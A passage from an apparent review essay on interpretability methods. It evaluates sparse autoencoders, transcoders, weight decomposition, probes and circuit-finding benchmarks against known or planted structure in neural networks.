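| TopK trained for several values of k at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The network was the same in every row, so much of the instability must come from the SAE. Researchers can almost eliminate it with the older ReLU design if they accept worse reconstruction. More training alone does not eliminate it. With TopK, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

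Some of the remaining instability may come from crowding in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 features that all lay in one plane. Independently trained SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. A latent for one of the other 20 had about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, because each run divided the plane differently. The SAEs therefore missed real features, though these were unusually hard to separate. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

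Stable latents can still be wrong. Absorption lowers the loss, so we should expect independent runs to make the same mistake.

### The part that SAEs leave out

An SAE's reconstruction never exactly equals the activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies this error for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using about 247,000 activations. The paper uses a linear map to try to predict the error vector from the activation, which could not work if the error were random noise. The map predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across SAEs. The SAEs therefore consistently missed certain parts of activation space.

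The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features the SAE has not yet learned. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. New SAEs trained on each part of the error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part, compared with 54 per cent in the predictable part. A slower, more powerful encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed the nonlinear error.

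Nonlinear error is the SAE failure most likely to reflect the network itself. If some of what a network represents is not a sparse sum of directions, for example because it is curved, no dictionary of directions, however large, will capture it efficiently. But the SAE can also create nonlinear error. Its encoder selects which latents to switch on, and a wrong selection produces an error that no linear map of the activation can predict. Nonlinear error also fell when SAEs could use more latents at once. A limit of about 60 active latents is the researcher's choice, and some tokens may need more.

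To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure its loss. They usually report the share of performance recovered:

share recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with SAE) / (loss after ablation − normal loss)

Here ablation means replacing the activation with its average or with zero. Leask and colleagues used averages and recovered 87.6 per cent in GPT-2 small with 768 latents and 97.0 per cent with 98,304. An SAE with 16,384 latents recovered 98.0 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

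These percentages make SAEs look better than they are, because the baseline is a model whose residual stream has been wiped out at one layer, and that model performs terribly. Suppose the normal loss is 3 and ablation raises it to 10. Recovering 97 per cent of the difference gives a loss of 3.21, so an SAE at just one layer raises the loss by 7 per cent. A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee the right latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the true features in synthetic data.

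### Tests against simple probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They hoped that a classifier using only a few meaningful latents would avoid relying on accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts included jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

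An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier with a single latent could not even fit the training data. One with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that probes on a few latents may fail because the network has no single feature for harmful intent. In that case, the probe on the original activations succeeds by combining many features, and a correct SAE would have no latent for harmful intent. But they also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and on unfamiliar prompts these did significantly worse than probes on the original activations. Both probes had the same labels and could use any direction, so the SAE must have discarded relevant information. This loss is a flaw in the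 SAE, whatever the network's features are.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE-based probes with standard methods across many datasets, including under difficult conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but on average they did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in every setting. Adding SAE probes to a combination of standard methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising early results for SAEs that disappeared each time the researchers found a stronger method for comparison.

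SAEs did have one practical success in the DeepMind study. They quickly revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team corrected this before training its probes. Without that correction, the linear probes might have relied on the brackets, so the comparison slightly favours the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover such problems. All these tests concern concepts that researchers had already labelled, so they don't show how well SAEs work when nobody knows what to look for.

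### Nested dictionaries

One fix is to change the loss so that absorption no longer lowers it. A nested dictionary, or Matryoshka SAE, has to reconstruct the activation several times, for example with its first 1,000 latents, then its first 10,000, and then all of them. The small groups reconstruct it best if they contain general features, because these occur most often.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is not. On the word "short", the first group should reconstruct as much of a + b as it can. If the "starts with S" latent fires, the group reconstructs a but not b, and the squared error is 1. If absorption has switched that latent off, the group reconstructs nothing and the squared error is 2. Absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ, but it now raises the reconstruction error by 1, so it lowers the total loss only if λ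 is above about 1.7. Chanin and colleagues used a λ of 0.00003 in their toy model.

Smith and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic about SAEs, thought that nested dictionaries had made substantial progress on absorption and combined latents. However, if both latents are in the same group, the extra penalty disappears and the old incentive returns. The researcher also has to choose the group sizes, and the design assumes that general features come before specific ones, which may not suit every part of a network. The TopK variant in the table, which trains for several values of k at once, uses a related idea. It was much more stable than ordinary TopK but reconstructed activations slightly worse.

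Gerasimov and colleagues fixed instability more directly. They collected latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The result explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But selecting latents this way would also keep any merged latent that most runs had learned.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, not the computation that produces them. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and tries to predict the block's output, using a wide hidden layer in which few latents are active. Its loss is

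L = |MLP(x) − T(x)|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where T(x) is the transcoder's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, introduced a way to trace circuits with it. The direct effect of latent i in an earlier layer on latent j in a later one is

effect = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only fᵢ depends on the input. The product dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every text, so researchers can read part of the model's general behaviour from the transcoders' weights. With SAEs, the effect passes through the MLP block's neurons, so researchers have to measure it again for each input. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one transcoder latent's encoder vector by the vectors for all the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "kowski" and "chenko", which suggested that the latent detected Eastern European surnames before anyone had looked at a text on which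 it fired.

Transcoder latents were about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. Researchers examined 50 of each from the same layer of a small model without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents.

A transcoder therefore fixes a shortcoming of SAEs, but it has the same sparsity penalty, so splitting and absorption still lower its training loss. It also introduces a new uncertainty, because it models how the block works rather than what an activation contains. Two different computations can give nearly the same outputs on ordinary text. If the transcoder's computation differs from the block's, its predictions may fail on unusual text.

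### Splitting up the weights

Goodfire's VPD, the method that Linsefors cited as evidence against superposition in neurons, avoids this uncertainty by working on the network's own weights. It splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ

Piece i reads the direction vᵢ from its input and writes the vector uᵢ. Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, suggests that this approach might solve feature splitting and the difficulty of defining a feature, because it looks for mechanisms rather than features.

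VPD trains a second network to estimate which pieces the model needs on each token (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). Training keeps this list short while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or completely switched off. There are too many combinations to test, so the training process searches for the most damaging ones.

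This requirement makes splitting harder. If one piece handles mathematics in general and another does the same job for algebra alone, an algebra problem gets the effect twice when both are on, and switching one off changes the output. Both pieces then count as needed, which makes the list longer. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, Braun and colleagues found less splitting with VPD than with transcoders, and VPD's pieces were about as interpretable as those of transcoders. They also edited some of the pieces by hand, which changed how the model predicts emoticons as they intended.

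Absorption is harder to exclude. Return to the directions a and b, and suppose a weight matrix writes u when it reads a and w when it reads b. There are two ways to split it:

W = uaᵀ + wbᵀ = u(a − b)ᵀ + (u + w)bᵀ

On the word "short", where the input is a + b, the first split needs both of its pieces. The second needs only one, because its piece that reads a − b outputs zero. On other S-words, each split needs one piece. The second split therefore needs fewer pieces overall, and it still adds up exactly to W and passes every ablation test on these inputs. This means VPD's requirements permit absorption whenever b never occurs without a, and within a single matrix they even favour it. The comparison of splitting does not show whether this happens in trained models, but the first-letter test that Chanin and colleagues used on SAEs could be adapted to find out.

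A single VPD piece can also combine unrelated mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs. Braun and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this but are not confident it is the best choice. A commenter in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that VPD would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

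The most immediate obstacle is the vast amount of computing power needed to decompose a large model's weights. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose decomposing only what the network uses on chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large task, and assigning everything else to one large catch-all piece. They report that the method recovers reproducible circuits in small language models. This reduces the computation needed, but a researcher has to decide in advance which behaviour to study, and whatever is in the catch-all piece stays unexplained.

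## Do the tools look for the wrong kind of structure?

SAEs, transcoders and VPD all describe a network with pieces that each read or write a single direction. Linear probes also look for single directions, and researchers have to choose in advance which property to probe for. An orderly network can look disorganized if researchers look for the wrong property or the wrong kind of structure. Several failures disappeared when researchers looked for a different property or for a structure other than a single direction.

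### A board game learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between two of the player's own. The network learned to predict the next legal move from 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares without the state of the board.

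Its top prediction broke the rules 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time after. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still broke the rules only 0.02 per cent of the time.

To test whether the network tracked the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent. Their error on the random network stayed at about 25 per cent, so their accuracy on the trained network depended on something that network had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented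 the board nonlinearly.

They also tested whether the network used this representation. They adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce.

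Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network and changed only the labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it didn't. In their comparison, linear probes reached at most 75 per cent accuracy with black and white labels, and 99.6 per cent with the new ones.

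A little arithmetic shows why the labels mattered so much. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, then

colour = m × t

A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. About 53 per cent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to the linear probes' actual accuracy. A nonlinear probe can multiply, so it was probably converting the network's labels into the researchers' labels, and that conversion was the nonlinear step.

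Interventions became simpler too. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added one fixed direction to the residual stream at each layer, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found attention heads that attended only to one player's moves, which is evidence for the new labels that doesn't depend on a probe. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites evidence that linear board representations appear even in transformers with one layer and one head.

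Since neither the network nor the type of probe had changed, the earlier failure came from the researchers' choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They give the example of a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravitation uses squared distance.

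The board doesn't fully explain the network either. Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable, so it may use a second, simpler method for those positions.

### Circles for days and months

New labels don't help if a property has no single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need at least two dimensions. Many apparent examples are two simpler features combined, so they excluded any feature that a change of axes can split into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as two breeds of dog. A circle can't be split this way, because its coordinates depend on each other through x² + y² = 1.

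To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. Three of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 formed circles, with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order.

They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in it with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation, so the models read the day from the circle. GPT-2 has the circle too but solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems, so having a circle is not enough to calculate with it.

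### Why an SAE cuts a circle into pieces

Suppose a network represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1. Latents can't be negative, but four of them, one for each direction along the two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly. A point halfway between two axes needs two latents at strength 0.71 each, which makes the sparsity penalty 1.41λ. With more latents around the circle, every point has one nearby, and the penalty falls.

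| Latents, evenly spaced | Highest penalty with two neighbouring latents | Highest squared error with one latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41λ | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1.04λ | 0.07 |
| 36 | 1.00λ | 0.01 |

The last column applies to SAEs limited to one active latent for the circle. In both cases a finer division lowers the loss, so the number of pieces depends on how many latents the dictionary has available for the circle. One latent might fire for early March and another for late March, and a researcher would not learn from either description that the network has a single two-dimensional object here.

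Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this with artificial data made from known curved shapes. When about four latents could be active at once, the SAE reconstructed each shape with its own small group of latents. With fewer, it broke the shapes up among unrelated groups, and with many more it spread each shape over redundant latents. They find that SAEs mix these solutions in practice, and suggest that this explains some of the instability between training runs. It could also explain why steering with a single latent often works badly, since changing one latent alone pushes the activation off the curve.

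They also developed a way to reassemble the pieces without labels. They record only whether each latent is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = 0), and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

hᵢ reflects how readily latent i fires by itself. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Latents that jointly reconstruct a shape have positive couplings, and latents that cover different stretches of it have negative ones, so a strong coupling of either sign suggests that two latents belong to the same shape. Looking only for latents with similar directions can miss this, since latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

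The method recovered the known shapes in the artificial data. In a language model, it found new shapes as well as ones that researchers had already identified using labelled examples. It has trouble when one latent contributes to several shapes, so Bhalla and colleagues consider it unreliable, though they know of no better method.

### A curve that counts characters

In October 2025, an Anthropic team reported finding a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations and working out how the model uses it. Emails, court rulings and computer code often have lines of fixed width, so a model trained on them has to predict where lines break. Although it receives text as tokens rather than characters, it must count the characters already on the line, compare the count with the line width and decide whether the next word fits.

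*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, which takes six dimensions to describe well. A linear probe can still predict the count very accurately (R² = 0.985), so an accurate probe doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction. On a straight line, the model would have to use enormous values or place neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would waste space.

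The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. Widths lie on a similar curve, and one attention head rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. The head therefore attends most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. If the count and the width each had only one dimension, the head could only multiply them, and the product would not peak where the count is slightly below the width.

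When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed. Ablating that part greatly affected predictions only where a line break came next.

The team had first tried to study the task with probes alone and made little progress. In hindsight, they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, much as in the Othello case. Ten dictionary latents, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, led them to the curve. The latents were useful clues, but an explanation in terms of them has many more parts than one in terms of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". Avoiding it takes researchers a lot of time and is much harder for concepts that have no obvious scale to measure them on.

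### Storing information by size

In some small networks the useful information is neither a direction nor a curve. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running state, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction and used its size to mark its position. With simplified numbers, the sequence "b, a, c" becomes

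state = 1 × b + 0.1 × a + 0.01 × c

The network outputs the strongest symbol, subtracts it and moves on to the next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. It needs only 30 directions, one per symbol. Using a separate direction for each symbol in each position would take nearly 300, and the state had as few as 48 dimensions.

No part of the space holds "the second symbol", so the standard linear method for replacing one symbol with another worked at most 1 per cent of the time in networks with 48 or 64 dimensions. A method that replaced symbols at the right magnitude worked 83 and 87 per cent of the time. Even an ordinary nonlinear probe couldn't read the whole sequence at once. The difficulty here comes from the network, but its scheme is simple once one knows what to look for.

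Nonlinear representation may also be rare. The contents of an onion representation can only be read in order, and networks with 512 or more dimensions learned a separate linear subspace for each position. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to nonlinearly represent a variable it uses. This is limited evidence of rarity, because most of the methods researchers use can find only linear representations.

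SAEs could also miss structure because features interact. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE for one layer of OpenLLaMA 3B together with extra terms, some of which multiply latents by each other. This reduced the reconstruction error by 41 per cent, but in an earlier version, linear terms accounted for 95.5 per cent of the correction. Most of the gain therefore came from a more flexible linear description, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that SAEs fall short because they leave out interactions.

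### When a shape is only a fit

A sceptic can object that researchers who are free to try circles, helices, twisting curves and onions will always find something that fits. This is true in the extreme case. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under mild assumptions that an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. The onion experiment has a milder version of this problem, because onion interventions also worked about 95 per cent of the time in the largest networks, which store positions linearly. The case for onions in the small networks therefore depends as much on the linear method failing there as on the onion method succeeding.

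The order of the weekdays around the circle is unlikely to be an accident. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, and only one matches the calendar. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders. But this is evidence only about the points. A smooth curve can pass through any seven points, and the stretches between them may have no meaning in the network.

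In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations along such a curve and found that distances on it matched distances in the model's behaviour. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the output of Llama 3.1 8B changes smoothly only when activations are moved near the end of the network, where they translate almost directly into scores for words. When they moved the activation at layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays.

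Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the gaps between days represent anything. Time of day was a good candidate because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday. Clock times shifted it by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" had a similar effect. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than two minutes. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

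Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the ring, so it did not fill the gaps either. In ordinary web text, after the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words, the activations fell into seven separate clusters.

This is good evidence that the model has seven distinct states arranged in a circle, and that the continuous ring comes from the curve-fitting. This conclusion may not apply to character counts or colours, because weekdays are already discrete. Gupta and colleagues also found that the scores for the weekday names explain a substantial part, but not all, of the step-like pattern.

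A network can also have a real shape and not use it for the calculation it seems suited to. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using neurons that it also uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around its circle of months. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

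This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the word naming the day or month. The model can use the circle to identify the month in the question even if the addition happens in another form. At the position where Llama adds the numbers, Feucht and colleagues found no reliable circle for the answer until several layers after the sum was complete.

Researchers can also test a shape on values they did not use to fit it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a language model's character counts with an idealised helix. The helix explained 69 per cent of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent when the range extended to 300. Training the model to follow the helix more closely made it better at breaking lines, so the shape is somewhat connected to the task. Training directly on the task worked better still, with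 an average error of 4.6 characters, compared with 7.3 for helix training.

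## Do the tools give the right answer when it is known in advance?

Researchers who fit a helix to a language model's activations can test the fit on new values, but they can't check it against a known correct answer. To do that, they need to run their tools on a system whose workings they already know. They can also run them on a network that has learned nothing, where any learned structure a tool reports is a false positive. Widely used tools have failed both kinds of test.

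### A microprocessor studied like a brain

One of the best-known tests on a system that was already understood comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip in early home computers. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from program instructions down to its 3,510 transistors. The simulation gave the state of every transistor while the chip started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

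Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked which of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Disabling any one of a few hundred others stopped one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed but didn't show what those transistors do.

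Other methods also gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. A statistical analysis of which regions of the chip influence each other found some real connections and missed others. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals picked up the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed real structure but fell far short of the account of the chip that an engineering student learns.

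Jonas and Kording had perfect access to the chip, so a lack of data can't explain the result. But the test was harsh in one respect, because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They think that disabling transistors would have told them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can get closer to isolating one operation by comparing prompts that differ in one word. The study also had no numerical score for understanding. Later tests use networks for which the exact answer is known, so a tool's answer can be checked against it.

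### Programs compiled into transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence x, a, c, x, the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

In the compiled network, an MLP block writes 1 into one entry of the residual stream if the current token is "x", and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages this entry over all positions so far and writes the result into another entry. The stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. A tool that explains this network correctly should find these two steps and nothing else.

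Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Every variable has its own direction, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights are zero. A tool could pass the test by relying on this tidiness, and researchers disagree about how much of it trained networks have. Lindner and colleagues made some compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped features they didn't need and stored less important ones in superposition, as Elhage and colleagues had found in their toy models.

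### Planted circuits

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known procedures instead of compiling the procedures into transformers. Of these procedures, 85 are Tracr programs. The other is a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had described in GPT-2 small. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, here "Mary".

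To plant a circuit, the researchers assign each step of the program to a part of the network. During training, they replace the value of one step in the program with its value on a different input. They make the same replacement in the activation of the assigned part, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. With this training alone, parts with no assigned step can still influence the answer, so Gupta and colleagues also replaced the activations of these parts and penalised any change in the output.

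Even so, Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate. Replacing the activations of parts outside the circuit with averages had almost no effect, but setting some of them to zero had large effects. In one network, half of the outside parts changed the output at least 75 per cent of the time when zeroed. Many researchers, however, consider zeroing unreliable.

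Five tools were tested on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes connections that make little difference, did best overall. Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, did poorly in its plain form, but with integrated gradients its results were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

In an earlier comparison that used circuits found by hand as the correct answer, ACDC did about as well as a method that learns which parts of a network it can switch off. ACDC was clearly better on the planted circuits. Gupta and colleagues also found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them so thoroughly. Plain attribution patching may therefore have failed partly because of how they planted the circuits.

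*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes one planted network, for the Mary and John task, in a larger benchmark of ordinary language models. On the planted network, a tool's score is the probability that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random connection from outside it. A perfect tool scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. Nobody knows the correct circuit for the ordinary models, so for those the benchmark measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, and a perfect score is 0.

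| Method | Planted circuit (1 is perfect) | GPT-2 small, same task (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Replacing each connection's value in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, with values from a contrasting prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

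Most of the tools recovered much of the planted circuit, but even the best one ranked a wrong connection above a right one in about a fifth of comparisons. The scores come from a single network in which random ranking averaged 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

The method that replaces each connection's value in turn surprisingly did worse than guessing on the planted circuit, even though it did best on GPT-2 and measures effects that the other tools only estimate. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it tests connections separately, so its results may not predict what happens when several change together. For instance, if two connections carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

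The tools also rank differently in the two columns. Attribution patching with average values came second on the planted circuit but last on GPT-2 among the real methods in the table. This is partly because the GPT-2 test used values from contrasting prompts, which favoured tools that did the same. Still, a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well without containing the right parts, and in an ordinary language model researchers can measure only how well it reproduces the behaviour.

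The benchmark's other half tests whether tools can locate a variable inthe model, such as the 1 that people carry when they add 17 and 25. Directions trained for the variable did best overall, while SAE latents did no better than the plain entries of the activation vector. The "correct" answer here is only a hypothesis about how the model works. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained directions for the carried digit gave the predicted answer in 65 per cent of tests at the best layer. The method may have missed the variable in the other tests, or the model may not add by carrying digits.

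Better tools have since closed some of the gap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on the benchmark found circuits more accurately by combining several tools, and located variables much better with nonlinear methods. The gains from nonlinear methods call for some caution, because a flexible enough translation can match any network to any algorithm.

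### Sparse autoencoders on invented features

The planted networks each perform one small task, so they have too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers instead test SAEs on artificial activations, which they make by adding up feature directions they have chosen.

Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They set each SAE to match, with 3,200 latents and 20 active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity above 0.8.

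When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other leading designs recovered almost none, and one found 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs failed because of how they learn.

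Real features vary greatly in how often they occur. When the artificial features also varied in this way, TopK recovered 43 per cent of them and the other SAE designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, although all the designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. The SAEs mainly found the most common features. The rarest features appeared in only about three of every million activations, so it is less clear in this version of the test that all the misses were due to flaws in the SAEs.

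*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial data. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and some tend to occur together. Many belong to hierarchies, so a feature for golden retrievers, for example, can be active only if the feature for dogs is. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, because SAEs trained on language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

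They treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and gave it an F1 score, which is high only if the latent fires on most occurrences of the feature and rarely on anything else. The nested dictionary, the best design, scored about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs didn't extract. The SAE score also leaves out the thousands of features that have no latent, which is partly why it is so much higher than the 7 to 9 per cent that Korznikov and colleagues found.

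One design, which chooses its latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but was poor at identifying features. Packing the features more tightly improved its reconstructions but made its latents less accurate, because the design exploited accidental overlaps between the features' directions.

Every feature in this artificial data is a direction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs, which is fair for this data. People who defend SAEs sometimes attribute their failures to language models, whose features may not be directions. A language model could contain curved features, in which case both the SAE and the assumption that features are directions would be at fault. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess how many features to include and how strongly to relate them, and that real networks may have properties nobody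 has thought to imitate.

### Why a failure proves more than a success

If a tool gives the wrong answer on a system whose workings are known, the error comes from the tool, whatever language models are like inside. Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool which can't find their planted circuits will not give faithful results on the most capable language models either. They are probably right, but a test system can have peculiarities that language models lack, such as the unusually small gradients in the planted networks. Anyone who uses the tool on a language model despite its failure on the test system needs a reason to think that the same error won't occur.

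A tool's success at finding planted circuits proves less than a failure would, because it gives no reason to think that large language models contain similar circuits. The planted networks have small, separate circuits because researchers trained them to have these and nothing else. A large language model uses the same neurons and attention heads for a huge number of tasks, and ordinary training doesn't require it to keep the tasks separate. If a language model does have small, separate circuits, a tool that is good at finding planted ones would be a good choice for finding them.

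A tool may also be biased towards tidy answers. Such a tool would do well on 86 networks with tidy circuits, but might produce an equally tidy circuit for a network that has none. Researchers can detect this bias only by testing the tool on networks without tidy circuits.

### Networks that have learned nothing

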